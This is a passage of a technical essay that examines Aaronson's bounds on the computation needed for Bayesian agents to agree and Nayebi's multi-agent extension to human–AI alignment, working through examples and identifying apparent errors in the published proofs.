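| State on the first level | f in the state below it | Alice's estimate there | Weight after her message of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

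If the true state were S, Bob's estimate after hearing 0.60 would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, which matches his message, so S keeps a weight of 1. If the true state were T, his estimate would be 0.65, which is 0.15 away from his message, so the weight of T falls to 0.25. Alice's new estimate is (1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3)/1.25 = 0.70.

With realistic noise, such a small tree would usually fail. For ε = 0.1, α is about 0.0024, so Alice's message would be within about 0.0024 of her estimate of 0.55. U would keep some weight only because her estimate there also happens to be exactly 0.55. If her estimate were not that close to the message in any of Bob's sampled states, every weight would be zero, and the formula for his estimate would divide zero by zero.

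### Why one state in thousands has to fit

If the listener assigns a message probability q, it needs about 1/q samples to find one state that could have produced that message. This is rarely a problem for one message, but the listener needs a state that could have produced every message so far, so the 1/q factors multiply.

Aaronson used a function to show that the standard protocol can be slow. Alice and Bob each hold a string of independent random signs, and each message reveals the sender's next sign. With ε = 0.01, his argument guarantees about 28 messages, 14 from each agent. The smoothing noise doesn't hide the signs, because the sender's two possible estimates are about 0.04 apart, while noise and rounding move the message by at most 0.0005.

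Each message is as predictable as a coin flip, so q is 1/2. But by the end Bob has learned 14 signs, and a string drawn from his original beliefs matches all of them with probability 1/2¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. He therefore needs a branching factor of about 16,384 to expect one match. A tree with this branching factor and 28 levels has about 2³⁹² states. If the strings contain only these 28 signs, there are just 2²⁸ possible states, about 268 million, so listing them all would take far less computation. The tree can be worth building only when the agents know so much that a complete list would be even larger.

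### How errors spread up the tree

To show that some branching factor is always large enough, Aaronson has to rule out conversations that almost no sampled state can explain. Let W be the average weight of the states an agent considered possible at the start. Each message from the other agent multiplies W by a factor proportional to that message's probability. For any γ, the chance that this factor is below γα/2 is less than γ, because unlikely messages are rarely sent. For example, if there are 2,000 possible messages, those that each have a probability below 1 in 200,000 have a combined probability of at most 1%.

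W can become extremely small, but Aaronson bounds the probability of this. If γ is at least 1/B, the chance that W has fallen to γ or less over t messages is below g^(t/2) × γ, where g = (4e/α) ln B.

The estimate at each point in the tree has two sources of error. First, it uses B sampled states instead of all of them, which adds an average error of at most 7g^(t/2+1)/√B. Second, its weights are wrong because they depend on estimates from the level below. Triangular noise has a bounded slope, so an error of η in one of those estimates changes a weight by at most η/α. The resulting error is at most 18g^(t/2+1) times the combined error in those estimates.

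An error on the lowest level can therefore grow by a factor of roughly g^(R/2) at each of the R levels above it. Combining the two sources over the whole tree gives

average error at the root ≤ (9R + 18)^R × g^(R²/2+R) × 7/√B.

The advantage of the referee, who tries to tell bounded agents from ideal Bayesians, is at most R/α times this error, plus a small amount for rounding. To keep it below ρ, √B has to outweigh g^(R²/2), which leads to Aaronson's figure for the branching factor:

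B of order (11/α)^(R²)/ρ².

The 11 is 4e, about 10.9, rounded up.

The published proof has two problems, though neither seems to invalidate the general conclusion. The smaller one is an algebraic error. The bound on B contains g to the power R² + 2R, and g contains ln B, so ln B should also be raised to that power, but the final formula raises it only to the power 2R. Aaronson's revised version for economists has the same formula. Correcting it adds about ln ln B to the ln(11/α) in the exponent of the amount of computation required, which makes the numbers much larger but changes the rate of growth only by a logarithmic factor.

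The other problem is that the proof applies the inequality about unlikely messages two levels down in Alice's tree without showing that it holds there. The inequality holds for messages as they appear from an agent's real position. But a state at that level gives Alice a string she doesn't really have, and the messages Bob actually sent might be nearly impossible if she had that string. The gap probably does little harm to the algorithm, since such states tend to lie on branches with low weight. The proof could probably be repaired by weighting each error by how well its branch explains the earlier messages, but the published version counts all branches equally.

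### The size of the bound

Each agent performs about B^R operations, where an operation means drawing a state or evaluating f. Aaronson uses R = 2/(δε²), the limit for the smoothed protocol, and the smallest permitted noise, α = ε/50. The number of operations is then of order

exp( 8 ln(550/ε)/(δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ρ)/(δε²) ).

The 1/(δ³ε⁶) comes from R³, and each factor of R has a separate cause. The first is that the tree has R levels. The second is that the states in it must explain up to R/2 messages from the same sender, which makes suitable states exponentially rare. The third is that errors can grow at each of the R levels, so the samples must be accurate enough to allow for that growth.

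For ε = δ = 1/2, Aaronson says the bound is more than 2^36,864 calls. Here R is 16, so R³ is 4,096, and 550/ε is 1,100, or about 2^10.1. The first term alone is therefore about 2^41,400. His exponent is exactly 4,096 × 9, so he seems to have rounded the base-2 logarithm down to 9, and "more than" is correct. With the algebraic slip corrected and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives about 2^107,000.

It also overstates the number of messages. As in the standard protocol, the mean square of the onlooker Charlie's estimate can rise by at most 1/4 in total. At ε = δ = 1/2 and α = 0.01, each message sent without agreement raises the mean square by more than 0.088, so the agents must agree by the third message. With R = 3 instead of 16, the corrected formula gives about 2^1,020. This removes almost all of the exponent, but the calculation is still far beyond any computer.

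If the number of messages is fixed, more noise means less computation, because α is in the denominator of 11/α. Wider noise hides larger errors from the referee and makes more of the sampled states consistent with each message. At ε = δ = 1/2, increasing α from ε/50 to ε/40 lowers the exponent from about 41,400 to 40,100. But noise also slows agreement, which Aaronson's analysis doesn't show because it uses 2/(δε²) messages for the whole permitted range of α. His proof gives a limit of 1/(δ(ε − 8α)²), which rises with α. Since the computation depends on the cube of the number of messages, the extra messages soon add more computation than the noise removes. With this limit and ε = 1/2, the α that minimizes computation is about ε/450, well below the range he allows.

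### What the bound shows

Aaronson emphasises that the number of operations doesn't depend on n, the number of bits each agent holds, whereas an ideal Bayesian's calculation can double with every extra bit. The running time may still depend on n, since drawing a state or evaluating f may take longer when n is larger. He suggests requiring these operations to take time logarithmic in n, using many processors in parallel. He also thinks this models people better, since they quickly find the facts that matter without going through everything they know.

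However, bounded agents could agree with much less work by sending each other their entire strings, which takes 2n bits, and then evaluating f once. Aaronson acknowledges this, and says that n must be very large for the problem to be interesting. But the simulation takes 2^1,020 steps or more, so full disclosure is less work for any string that could physically exist. The simulation would be better only if it took vastly fewer steps, or if the agents couldn't transmit what they know, as when someone's judgement rests on years of experience that can't be written out as a string of bits.

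An upper bound like this shows how much computation is enough, not how much is necessary, so 2^36,864 is no evidence that two people need that long to agree. It is also weak evidence that computation is no obstacle to agreement. Aaronson says that complexity is not a "fundamental" barrier. The theorem supports him if he means that the computation required does not grow exponentially with what the agents know, but it doesn't show that any real pair of agents has enough computing power to carry out the procedure.

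He defends the algorithm by arguing that the first efficient algorithm for a problem is often impractical, with a running time of, say, n⁴⁰, and that others usually improve it. He conjectures that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could fall to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²), which correspond to R² and R. An exponent proportional to R² would be natural if errors didn't build up from level to level, since the tree would still need R levels and enough branches to find rare states. An exponent proportional to R would mean that a fixed branching factor was enough, however long the conversation lasted.

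Even the best of these would not make the method practical. At ε = δ = 0.1, 1/(δε²) is 1,000, and 2^1,000 steps are still far too many to run. A usable algorithm would have to run in time polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Aaronson lists finding such an algorithm, or proving that none exists, as an open problem.

There seems to be no published improvement on the two-agent bound, and later authors have mostly tried other approaches. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes Aaronson's result as a reduction from taking part in an agreement protocol to computing and sampling correct posteriors. It instead looks for algorithms that run in polynomial time in the worst case. Bedaywi and colleagues avoid simulation by grouping each agent's possible observations so that any short protocol achieves nearly the same reward as before. The agents then only need to report their groups, but the running time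 is still exponential in n.

Lower bounds on the computation are missing too. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds for a more general agreement problem, but they are on the number of bits exchanged, not on computation. The closest evidence comes from Hązła and colleagues, who studied opinion networks and showed that working out a rational opinion after 2K rounds can be as hard as evaluating a logical formula with K alternating layers of "for all" and "there exists". Alternating layers of possibilities also make the sampling tree large, so some of the computation in a long conversation may be necessary whatever method the agents use. But their networks contain many agents, and the result doesn't carry over to two. About the two-agent results, they say only that the caveats are "perhaps unavoidable".

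### Sampling after each message

The tree is so large because the agents can only sample from their beliefs before the conversation. They draw states without using the messages, then discard nearly all of them because they don't fit. If Alice could sample directly from her beliefs after hearing Bob's messages, every sample would fit the conversation, and she could compute each new estimate as a plain average, without the tree.

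In the example with independent signs, this is easy. Suppose Bob has learned the first 14 signs of Alice's longer string. The remaining signs are independent of those, so he copies the 14 and flips a fair coin for each of the others. Every string he produces agrees with everything she has told him, whereas flipping a coin for every sign would produce such a string only once in 16,384 tries on average.

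The cost of conditional sampling is also easy to calculate. To keep the referee's advantage below ρ over R messages, the average error in each estimate must be at most ρα/R, leaving rounding aside. An average of s samples of a quantity between 0 and 1 has an average error of at most 1/(2√s), so s = (R/(2ρα))² samples are enough for each message. Over the whole conversation, this comes to

R³/(4ρ²α²) samples.

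R³ is now a factor instead of an exponent. For the 28 messages in the example, with α = 0.00025 and ρ = 0.01, the total is about 9 × 10¹⁴ samples, or ten days at a billion samples a second. For the full 2,000 messages, at ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 3 × 10¹⁸. Nearly all of these samples are needed to satisfy the referee. If the agents only want their 28 estimates to be within 0.001 of the ideal ones, with 95% confidence, about 100 million samples are enough.

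Aaronson thinks real agents would have at least some ability of this kind. They can sample when they enter the conversation, and what they know then presumably includes what they learned from earlier conversations. It would be odd if they could take account of those conversations but not the current one at all.

This is plausible when messages have simple consequences, but some messages are easy to check against a state and still make it hard to sample a state that fits them. Suppose each of Alice's messages revealed one bit of a cryptographic hash of her string, a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Each bit would be about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Bob could easily test any string he drew. But after 128 messages he would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a string that matched, since no faster method is known for a good hash function.

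To sample after each message, agents must already be able to interpret the messages, which is what the tree was meant to let them do. In the example with signs, Bob can interpret Alice's messages because he knows his own signs. After the first message, a higher estimate from Alice means that her new sign matches his last one. In general, he has to work out what Alice would have estimated with each string she might hold. Aaronson asks whether a better simulation is possible when the prior has a compact description, such as a graphical model, which records which facts depend directly on one another. Independent signs are the simplest case, with no dependencies. As more facts depend on one another, a single message can change the probabilities of many of them at once, and the agents may no longer be able to sample by fixing some facts and flipping coins for the rest.

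## Agents who start from different beliefs, and many agents and questions

The results so far assume two agents, one question and a common prior. Nayebi extended the theory to any number of agents and questions and dropped the common prior, but still let the agents compute without limit. The motive was AI alignment, where the agents are human raters and AI systems, the questions concern objectives such as honesty or privacy, and the messages are ratings or safety flags.

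There are M questions and N agents. Each question has its own set of at most D possible states and quantity f between 0 and 1, and each agent has its own prior over those states. The agents (M,N,ε,δ)-agree if, for every question and every pair of agents, the two agents' estimates of f differ by at most ε with probability more than 1 − δ.

All the agents use the same f, so a dispute about whether honesty matters more than kindness has to be modeled as a dispute about facts, such as which answer people would endorse on reflection. The definition also doesn't specify whose prior the probability 1 − δ comes from. When agents share a prior, there is only one to use, but here agents may differ on how likely the group is to agree.

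### Prior distance

Nayebi measures how far apart two priors are by their prior distance ν, which is the smallest possible value of

‖P_A − p‖₁ + ‖P_B − p‖₁

over all probability distributions p. The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences over all states. If each agent has one definite prior, ν is simply ‖P_A − P_B‖₁, because a detour through a third distribution never shortens the distance. It is 0 for identical priors and 2 for priors that have no possible state in common.

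Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin and look only at their own. Alice thinks the coins are fair and independent, so she gives each of the four results a probability of 0.25. Bob suspects the coins are linked, so he gives 0.4 to each of the two matching results and 0.1 to each of the others. Their probabilities differ by 0.15 for each result, and the four differences add up to ν = 0.6.

Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* had introduced the idea in a slightly different form, as a property of agents' current beliefs. Many priors lead to the same posteriors, because an agent who knows which cell contains the true state no longer uses the probabilities it gave to the other cells. In this version, the distance is zero whenever a single prior would give every agent the posteriors it has, even if their actual priors differed.

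Hellman also linked the distance to betting. A smaller distance puts a lower limit on the gain that all parties to a bet can openly expect, measured as a fraction of the largest amount at stake. In an example from *Almost Common Priors*, the distance is less than one billionth. A bet might then have to put billions of dollars at stake in some states before it could be common knowledge that everyone expects to win more than a few pennies.

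### Passing estimates around a network

In Nayebi's protocol, the agents take the questions one at a time. For each one, they talk until a common prior fits their beliefs, and then continue as if they had always shared that prior.

The agents may not all be able to communicate directly, so they pass estimates along the links of a network, following a scheme of Aaronson's. They choose two spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect everyone without forming a loop. One tree leads outward from a chosen agent and the other leads back. Each agent waits to hear from those before it in the tree, updates its beliefs, and then sends its current estimate. A tree connecting N agents has N − 1 links, so one pass through both trees takes 2(N − 1) messages. After that pass, anything one agent has revealed can have influenced all the others.

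Nayebi argues that if any two agents still disagree, some agent must receive a surprising message during such a pass. As in the two-agent protocol, the surprise splits a cell of the recipient's knowledge partition. A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, so the N agents' partitions can split at most N(D − 1) times in total. Each split takes order N messages, so the splitting must end within order N²D messages. Hellman had proved that agents have a common prior once their partitions are fine enough, and Nayebi concludes that order N²D messages always produce a common prior.

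### Solving for the prior

The agents find this prior by solving a linear program, which here means finding state probabilities that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The probabilities must be nonnegative, add up to 1, and have the same ratios as each agent's posterior within each cell of that agent's partition.

Take three states. Alice's prior is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and she can tell only whether the true state is 3. Bob's prior is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and he can tell only whether it is 1. In the cell {1, 2}, Alice considers state 1 three times as likely as state 2. In the cell {2, 3}, Bob considers state 3 three times as likely as state 2. The program is therefore

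x₁ = 3x₂, x₃ = 3x₂, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1,

and its solution is (3/7, 1/7, 3/7). The two priors are 0.8 apart, yet a single prior accounts for everything Alice and Bob now believe, and they haven't exchanged a message.

The two coins turn out differently. Let HT stand for the probability that Alice's coin shows heads and Bob's shows tails, and similarly for the other results. Whatever Alice sees, she considers both sides of Bob's coin equally likely. Whatever Bob sees, he considers a match four times as likely as a mismatch. This gives

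HH = HT, TH = TT, HH = 4 × TH, TT = 4 × HT.

Together, the equations give HH = 4 × TH = 4 × TT = 16 × HT = 16 × HH, so every unknown must be 0. The unknowns therefore can't add up to 1, and no common prior exists.

In the coin example, the ratios form a loop, so they are consistent only if they multiply to 1. In the three-state example, the cells overlap in a chain with no loop, so the agents can satisfy the ratios one at a time. Hellman and Samet (2012) call such partitions tight, meaning that any increase in an agent's knowledge would also increase what is common knowledge. In *How Common Are Common Priors?*, they showed that agents with tight partitions have a common prior whatever their posteriors are.

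Splitting cells removes loops. For example, if Alice tells Bob which side her coin shows, he knows the result, and his two equations disappear. Any prior that makes HH as likely as HT and TH as likely as TT then fits both agents.

### Conversations that get stuck

Nayebi's argument depends on disagreement causing surprise, but agents without a common prior can disagree without surprising each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a coin and estimate the probability that the coins match. Alice's estimate is 0.5 whichever side her coin shows, and Bob's is always 0.8. Neither learns anything from the other's announcement, so no cell splits and the linear program stays unsolvable. They can repeat 0.5 and 0.8 forever, although N²D is only 16 here. Aumann's theorem rules this out for agents who share a prior, but Alice and Bob have different priors.

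They could settle the matter by announcing their coins instead of their estimates. But if someone else tossed the coins and showed them to nobody, Alice and Bob would have nothing to tell each other, and their estimates would stay at 0.5 and 0.8. Hellman's theorem assumes that partitions keep getting finer, but conversation can refine them only as far as the group's existing information allows.

This gives a test of when talking can produce a common prior. Suppose the agents pool everything they know, so that they all have the same partition. A prior that gives every state positive probability can then match all their posteriors only if those posteriors are identical. Any such prior that fit their beliefs earlier would still fit after pooling. So the construction can work only for agents who would hold the same beliefs after sharing all their information.

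The published theorem lacks this condition and is false without it. The condition is also severe, because it excludes differences that would remain after the agents had shared all their information, and those are arguably what people mean by different worldviews. Even a trivial difference blocks the construction. If Alice and Bob have no information left to share and put the chance of a match at 0.500 and 0.501, they agree for practical purposes, but the algorithm as written will search forever for a common prior.

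### Adopting a prior that nobody held

When the program does have a solution, adopting it changes neither anyone's current beliefs nor their responses to later messages, which depend only on the ratios within cells. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistencies of Beliefs*, propose interpreting common priors in general as a sign that the players' beliefs are consistent with one another. On their account, it makes no sense to speak of an earlier stage at which everyone held the prior.

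The meaning of the guarantee does change, because "with probability 1 − δ" now refers to the constructed prior, which can be very different from the agents' original beliefs. In an example with ten states in a row, Alice's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ..., {9, 10}, and she gives each a prior probability of 1/5. Bob's cells are {1}, {2, 3}, ..., {8, 9}, {10}, and he gives 1/10 to each single state and 1/5 to each pair. Both agents consider the higher-numbered state in each of their pairs twice as likely as the lower-numbered one.

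Only one common prior fits, and its probabilities double from each state to the next, from 1/1,023 up to 512/1,023. It gives states 1 to 6 a combined probability of 6%, whereas Alice originally gave them 60% and Bob gave them 57%.

Now let f be 0.9, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 in the first six states and 0 in the last four. Alice's and Bob's estimates differ by at least 0.3 in each of the first six states and by less than 0.1 in the others. They (0.1, 0.1)-agree under the constructed prior before either has spoken, but they probably disagree under either agent's own prior.

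Agents who are willing to change their minds have an easier option. They must know one another's priors to interpret one another's estimates, so they could all adopt the average of those priors before they start talking. In the coin example, both would then put the chance of a match at 0.65 and agree immediately. Unlike the linear program, averaging always gives an answer.

It is harder to say whether a rational agent should do this. Aaronson repeats an argument from Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their friends, their schooling or their genes. Before that influence they had the same prior, so their apparent priors are really posteriors that reflect different experiences. Someone who would have held the opposite opinion with different genes has little reason to favour the one they hold. This is a reason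 to give other people's priors some weight, but it doesn't show that the weights should be equal.

### How many messages the protocol needs

For agents to whom the construction applies, Nayebi gives a limit on the total number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term covers the search for common priors, and the second covers the conversations that follow. For two agents, one question, 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, the terms are 4,000 and 1.28 million, ignoring constant factors. The bound has the same order if the agents send only "high", "medium" or "low".

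The second term is larger than it needs to be. Aaronson had proved that N agents with a common prior need order Nd²/(δε²) messages for every pair to (ε,δ)-agree, but Nayebi cites this theorem with δ² in place of δ, and the extra factor grows in the later steps. Here d is the diameter of the network, the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. The diameter matters because a disagreement of ε between distant agents can consist of much smaller gaps between neighbours, which are slower to close.

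With Aaronson's original formula, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In a one-way ring, the worst case, d is about N, so the limit is of order N³/(δε²).
2. For all pairs to agree at once, each pair's chance of failure has to be about δ/N². This raises the limit to N⁵/(δε²).
3. For all M questions to succeed together, δ must also be divided by M, and the agents hold M conversations. The total is M²N⁵/(δε²).

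This is smaller than Nayebi's term by a factor of MN²/δ. In the example, it is 32,000 instead of 1.28 million. The two-agent proof needs only 1,000 messages because it doesn't have to allow for rings or many pairs.

The shape of the network also makes a large difference. For ten agents and one question, with ε and δ still at 0.1, Nayebi's second term is 10¹¹ and the corrected term is 10⁸. If one agent acts as a hub for the others, so that d = 2, the corrected term falls to 4 × 10⁶.

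The search for a common prior can also be much shorter. Each agent can say which cell of its partition it is in, which takes at most log₂D bits, rounded up. With 1,000 states, Alice and Bob can pool everything they know by sending ten bits each. If no common prior fits them after that, further messages won't produce one, so the limit of 4,000 messages is far more than they need. If the state is described by 100 yes-or-no facts, each agent needs to send at most 100 bits, while the limit is about 5 × 10³⁰ messages.

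### Three lower bounds

Nayebi also proves lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange, however much computing power they have. Each is a worst-case bound, meaning that some questions and priors require at least that much communication.

| Protocols covered | Main conditions | Bits required, at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| All protocols | None | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Smooth protocols | The agents' beliefs end up closer together than their priors by more than a set margin | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
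| Protocols whose bits shift likelihoods by a bounded factor | The partitions start out tight, and the agents first establish a common prior from the ratios of their posteriors | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The bound for all protocols has the same log(1/ε) as the two-agent bound, multiplied by the number of questions and roughly by the number of pairs of agents. Some questions with N agents need fewer bits. Suppose 100 agents each hold a number between 0 and 1 and want to estimate the average. They can pass a rounded running total down a line and then send the result back. For ε = 0.1, this takes about 2,200 bits, while N² log₂(1/ε) is about 33,000.

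For smooth protocols, the measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It starts at ν/2 and must end below ν/2 − δ. When ε is 1/2 or less, the additional term in the resulting bound can at most double it, because the theorem only covers ν up to 1 and log₂(1/ε) is at least 1. Nayebi calls the bound a strict improvement, but its order of growth doesn't change.

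The bound with Dν is much larger. For two agents, D = 1,000, ν = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, it is about 3,200 bits per question, close to the 4,000 messages in the upper bound. Nayebi presents the two bounds as nearly matching for this class of protocols.

However, its conditions don't fit together well. If the partitions are tight at the start, a common prior already exists, and the linear program has a solution before the first message, as in the three-state example. The agents could then need Dν bits only if they had to tell one another the posteriors that go into the program. But the algorithm behind the upper bound takes those posteriors as given, and agents who didn't know them couldn't interpret one another's estimates.

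The limit on likelihoods causes a further mismatch. It requires that a message of b bits be at most βᵇ times as probable in one state as in another, for some fixed β. Every message that can occur can then occur in every state, so no message rules out a state or splits a cell. The N²D in the upper bound comes from counting such splits. Nayebi says that the protocol with three levels can be adapted to satisfy the limit with β = 3 with little overhead, but the argument that counts splits wouldn't apply to the adapted version.

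Agents who stay within the limit can still report their cells. With β = 3, they can send each bit correctly three times out of four and use an error-correcting code to make the remaining errors rare. This takes on the order of log D bits. Communication proportional to D can therefore be necessary only for agents who must agree by way of the ratios, as the theorem requires.

### "All human values"

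Nayebi argues from these results that encoding "all human values" in AI systems is inherently intractable, even for ideal reasoners, and calls this a "no free lunch" principle. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi repeated the claim and recommended choosing small sets of objectives instead.

Only the bound for all protocols is general enough to support such a claim, and it grows in proportion to M. For two agents, a million questions and ε = 0.1, it is about 13 million bits, or less than two megabytes, ignoring constant factors. For a thousand agents, it is about 400 gigabytes. Computers routinely exchange that much data, though people couldn't supply it by rating responses.

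The amount becomes intractable if M is astronomically large. Nayebi's example has a separate objective for every possible state, which makes M proportional to D. The theorem doesn't show that human values are like this, so that would have to be assumed. A single f already assigns a number to every state, so "How good is this outcome, all things considered?" would count as one question in this framework, even though the answer depends on everything people care about.

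The framework also gives each question its own set of states, so nothing the agents learn about one question helps with another. But views about lying, promises and privacy are related, and agreeing on a principle can settle many cases at once. The bound for M questions may therefore be far too high when the questions are related.

In the discussion section, Nayebi makes the narrower claim that an exponentially large set of values requires at least exponential communication. This follows from the bound when the objectives are separate. The broader claim in the abstract also needs an argument that human values form such a set.

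The Dν bound doesn't provide a way around this, because it isn't specific to values. The number of states could be exponential even with only two questions, but the bound would apply equally to two people with different priors discussing tomorrow's weather, and they can avoid it by telling each other what they have seen.

The advice to limit the number of objectives is reasonable even if the work grows only linearly, because each new objective takes more of the raters' time. But the example of the coins that nobody has seen is a better model of deep disagreement about values than any of these bounds. Alice and Bob have no more information to exchange in that example, so sending more bits won't bring them to agreement unless one of them gives up their prior.

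## How long people and AI systems with limited computation would need

All of these bounds ignore computation time. Nayebi also considers agents that spend time on every message, and counts the time of people and AI systems separately because asking a person usually takes longer than asking a model. Like Aaronson's bounded agents, these agents can only evaluate f and draw states from any agent's initial beliefs.

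These requirements are demanding when some agents are people and others are machines. A human rater must be able to sample from the AI system's prior, an ability Nayebi describes as a limited "theory of mind". The rater must also score any state correctly on seeing it. Nayebi has in mind tasks whose outcome people can check without following every step that led to it. The theorem doesn't cover supervisors who can't tell whether an AI system's answer is right, because they lack this scoring ability.

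### The time bound

For each question, the agents work in two stages. They build sampling trees from their own priors and exchange estimates until a linear program finds a common prior that fits everyone's beliefs. They then build new trees from that prior and exchange estimates until they agree. Every message carries triangular smoothing noise. The total time is at most of order

M × T × (B^S + B^R),

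where B^S covers the search for a common prior, B^R covers the conversation after it, and

S = N²D × ln(δ₁/(3MN²D)) / ln(1/α),

R = 9M²N⁷/(δ₂ε)²,

T = q × (human sampling time + human evaluation time) + (N − q) × (AI sampling time + AI evaluation time).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | Number of questions |
| N and q | Number of agents, and how many of them are human (at least one, but not all) |
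| D | Largest number of possible states for any question |
| ε | Largest gap between two estimates that counts as agreement |
| δ₁ | Allowed probability of failing to find the common priors |
| δ₂ | Allowed probability of failing to agree after finding them |
| α | Half-width of the smoothing noise, between ε/50 and ε/40 |
| B | Branching factor of the trees, at least 1/α |

S and R are estimates of the number of messages in each stage. A sampling tree needs one level for each message, so a tree for R messages holds on the order of B^R states.

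The theorem does not specify B. If the agents must also meet the indistinguishability standard with bias ρ, Nayebi uses Aaronson's branching factor, (11/α)^(R²)/ρ², for the second set of trees, so B^R becomes (11/α)^(R³)/ρ^(2R). The next table shows how doubling D, N or M changes each exponent.

| Doubled quantity | Search exponent S | Conversation exponent R | Exponent R³, with the indistinguishability standard |
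|---|---|---|---|
| States, D | Slightly more than doubles | No change | No change |
| Agents, N | Slightly more than quadruples | 128 times larger | About 2.1 million times larger |
| Questions, M | Rises slightly | 4 times larger | 64 times larger |

If a state consists of n yes-or-no facts, D is 2ⁿ, so the search time is doubly exponential in n. The time people and AI systems take per operation only multiplies the total. If every human operation took a microsecond instead of a minute, the total would shrink by a factor of at most 60 million, which would turn a number like 10^12,000 into 10^11,992.

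The table treats the logarithm in S as positive. It is negative as printed, and this turns out to be more than a misprint.

### The number for two agents

Nayebi shows how large the bound can be with an example that has two agents, one question and ε = δ = ρ = 1/2. The first preprint gave about 10^(26 billion) calls to the two operations. A revised preprint raised this to about 10^(19 trillion) because it divides the allowed probability of failure among three parts of the procedure. This triples 1/δ, which multiplies R by 9 and R³ by 729.

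Both preprints calculate the number for a question with a single possible state. Two agents who know this give that state probability 1, evaluate f once and get the same estimate. They agree before the first message, so the example doesn't show how hard it is to reach agreement. Nayebi's AAAI version no longer mentions the single state and instead assumes that the agents share a prior. The number stays the same because D appears only in the search term, and a shared prior makes the search unnecessary.

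Aaronson's formula for two agents who share a prior gives a far smaller number. With the same ε, δ and ρ, it allows 16 messages and needs about 10^12,500 calls. Nayebi's formula allows 18,432 messages, 1,152 times as many. A factor of 128 comes from N⁷, which allows for many agents passing messages around a ring, and the remaining factor of 9 comes from dividing the probability of failure. The exponent depends on the cube of the number of messages, so it is about 1.5 billion times as large. Nayebi's appendix cites Aaronson's smaller message count for a pair of agents before generalizing it to N agents, but the example uses the general formula for a pair.

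The figure in this example is also partly arbitrary, because both formulas for R leave out constant factors. This matters little when R is a number of messages, but if the true count were twice as large, the exponent R³ would be eight times as large. The correction to the message count for N agents described earlier would replace R with 3MN⁵/(δ₂ε²), or 768 messages here, and reduce the figure to about 10^(1.4 billion).

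### Problems in the search for a common prior

In Nayebi's argument, the agents get closer to a common prior whenever one of them receives a message that surprises it. The appendix to the revised preprint therefore has to show that agents who disagree will soon produce a surprise. It considers a message that the sender is likely to send, with probability at least γ, but that the receiver thinks at most half as likely. It bounds the chance that this message has still not appeared after t rounds by

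g^(t/2) × max(γ, 1/B), where g = (4e/α) ln B.

Since g is greater than 1, this bound rises with each round, although the probability that the message remains unsent should fall. With α = γ = 0.01 and B = 100, the bound is about 50 after two rounds, but a probability can't exceed 1.

The inequality comes from Aaronson's analysis of sampling trees, where it limits the chance that few of the sampled states still fit the conversation. That bound correctly rises with the length of the conversation, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain an improbable message. Nayebi applies the inequality to a different event, where the proof needs a minimum number of rounds. Requiring the bound to be small instead gives a maximum, which is negative when the allowed probability of failure is small. This produces the negative logarithm that remains in Nayebi's AAAI version.

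For two agents, one question, 1,000 states, ε = δ₁ = 0.1 and α = 0.002, S is about −7,500. A tree can't have a negative number of levels, and B^S is so close to zero that the search would take practically no time. Reversing the sign gives a tree of about 10^20,300 states when B is as small as the theorem allows, but it doesn't repair the proof. If the message had an independent chance γ of appearing in each round, about ln(1/μ)/γ rounds would reduce the probability of failure to μ. But much of the uncertainty concerns the state, which stays the same throughout the conversation, so waiting longer won't help if the sender would never send the message in the true state.

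Noise causes another difficulty. Nayebi bounds the length of the search by counting how often messages split cells of a knowledge partition, but smoothed messages mostly change only the weights of states. In the earlier example of two states with estimates of 1,000/2,048 and 1,003/2,048, a message of 1,001/2,048 changed Bob's beliefs but not his partition.

The appendix still describes the agents' knowledge by partitions after it introduces noise. One could restore the partitions by including every random offset in the description of the state. In the example, each message has nine possible offsets, so the number of states would grow ninefold with every message. The limit on the length of the search is proportional to the number of states, so it would grow faster than the number of messages. Having the sender repeat the same estimate with fresh noise is more promising. If the first of the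 two states is true, each message has a 24% chance of falling outside the range that the second allows, so ruling out the second takes about four repetitions on average.

The linear program also has to work with sampled beliefs. It needs the ratio of the probabilities of each pair of states in a cell. Nayebi claims in an appendix that if an agent estimates each probability to within ε, the ratio is also accurate to within ε, but this fails for rare states. With ε = 0.1, an estimate of a probability of 0.001 could be anything from 0 to 0.101, and dividing by it could give almost any ratio. Small errors also cause problems because the program requires exact equality. If the ratios around a loop should multiply to 1 but their estimates multiply to 1.003, the program finds no common prior. Allowing a small tolerance would probably solve this, but the proof would have to show how the tolerance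 affects the agents' later estimates.

The agents could handle 1,000 states more simply by storing the probability of each state in a list, as the linear program does anyway, and updating the list after each message. Ten million draws from a prior give all 1,000 probabilities with a total error of about 0.01. The agents would need to know which states each agent can tell apart, but Nayebi's model already assumes this. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the search term grows exponentially with it, so a search tree is never worth building, however large D is.

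### Whether noise or limited computation is responsible

According to the abstract of the first preprint, agents with limited computation and noisy messages, which represent obfuscated intent, face additional exponential slowdowns. The abstract doesn't make clear whether the limited computation or the noise causes them. For agents who share a prior, changing one at a time makes the cause clear.

Agents with unlimited computing power lose little by adding smoothing noise. At ε = δ = 1/2, the limit rises from 8 messages to 16. Nayebi notes in the appendix that the noisy protocol has the same order of growth as the noiseless one when two agents share a prior. With the noise, the computation becomes exponential if the agents can draw states only from their beliefs before the conversation, because they then need sampling trees. The computation falls again if they can also sample after each message.

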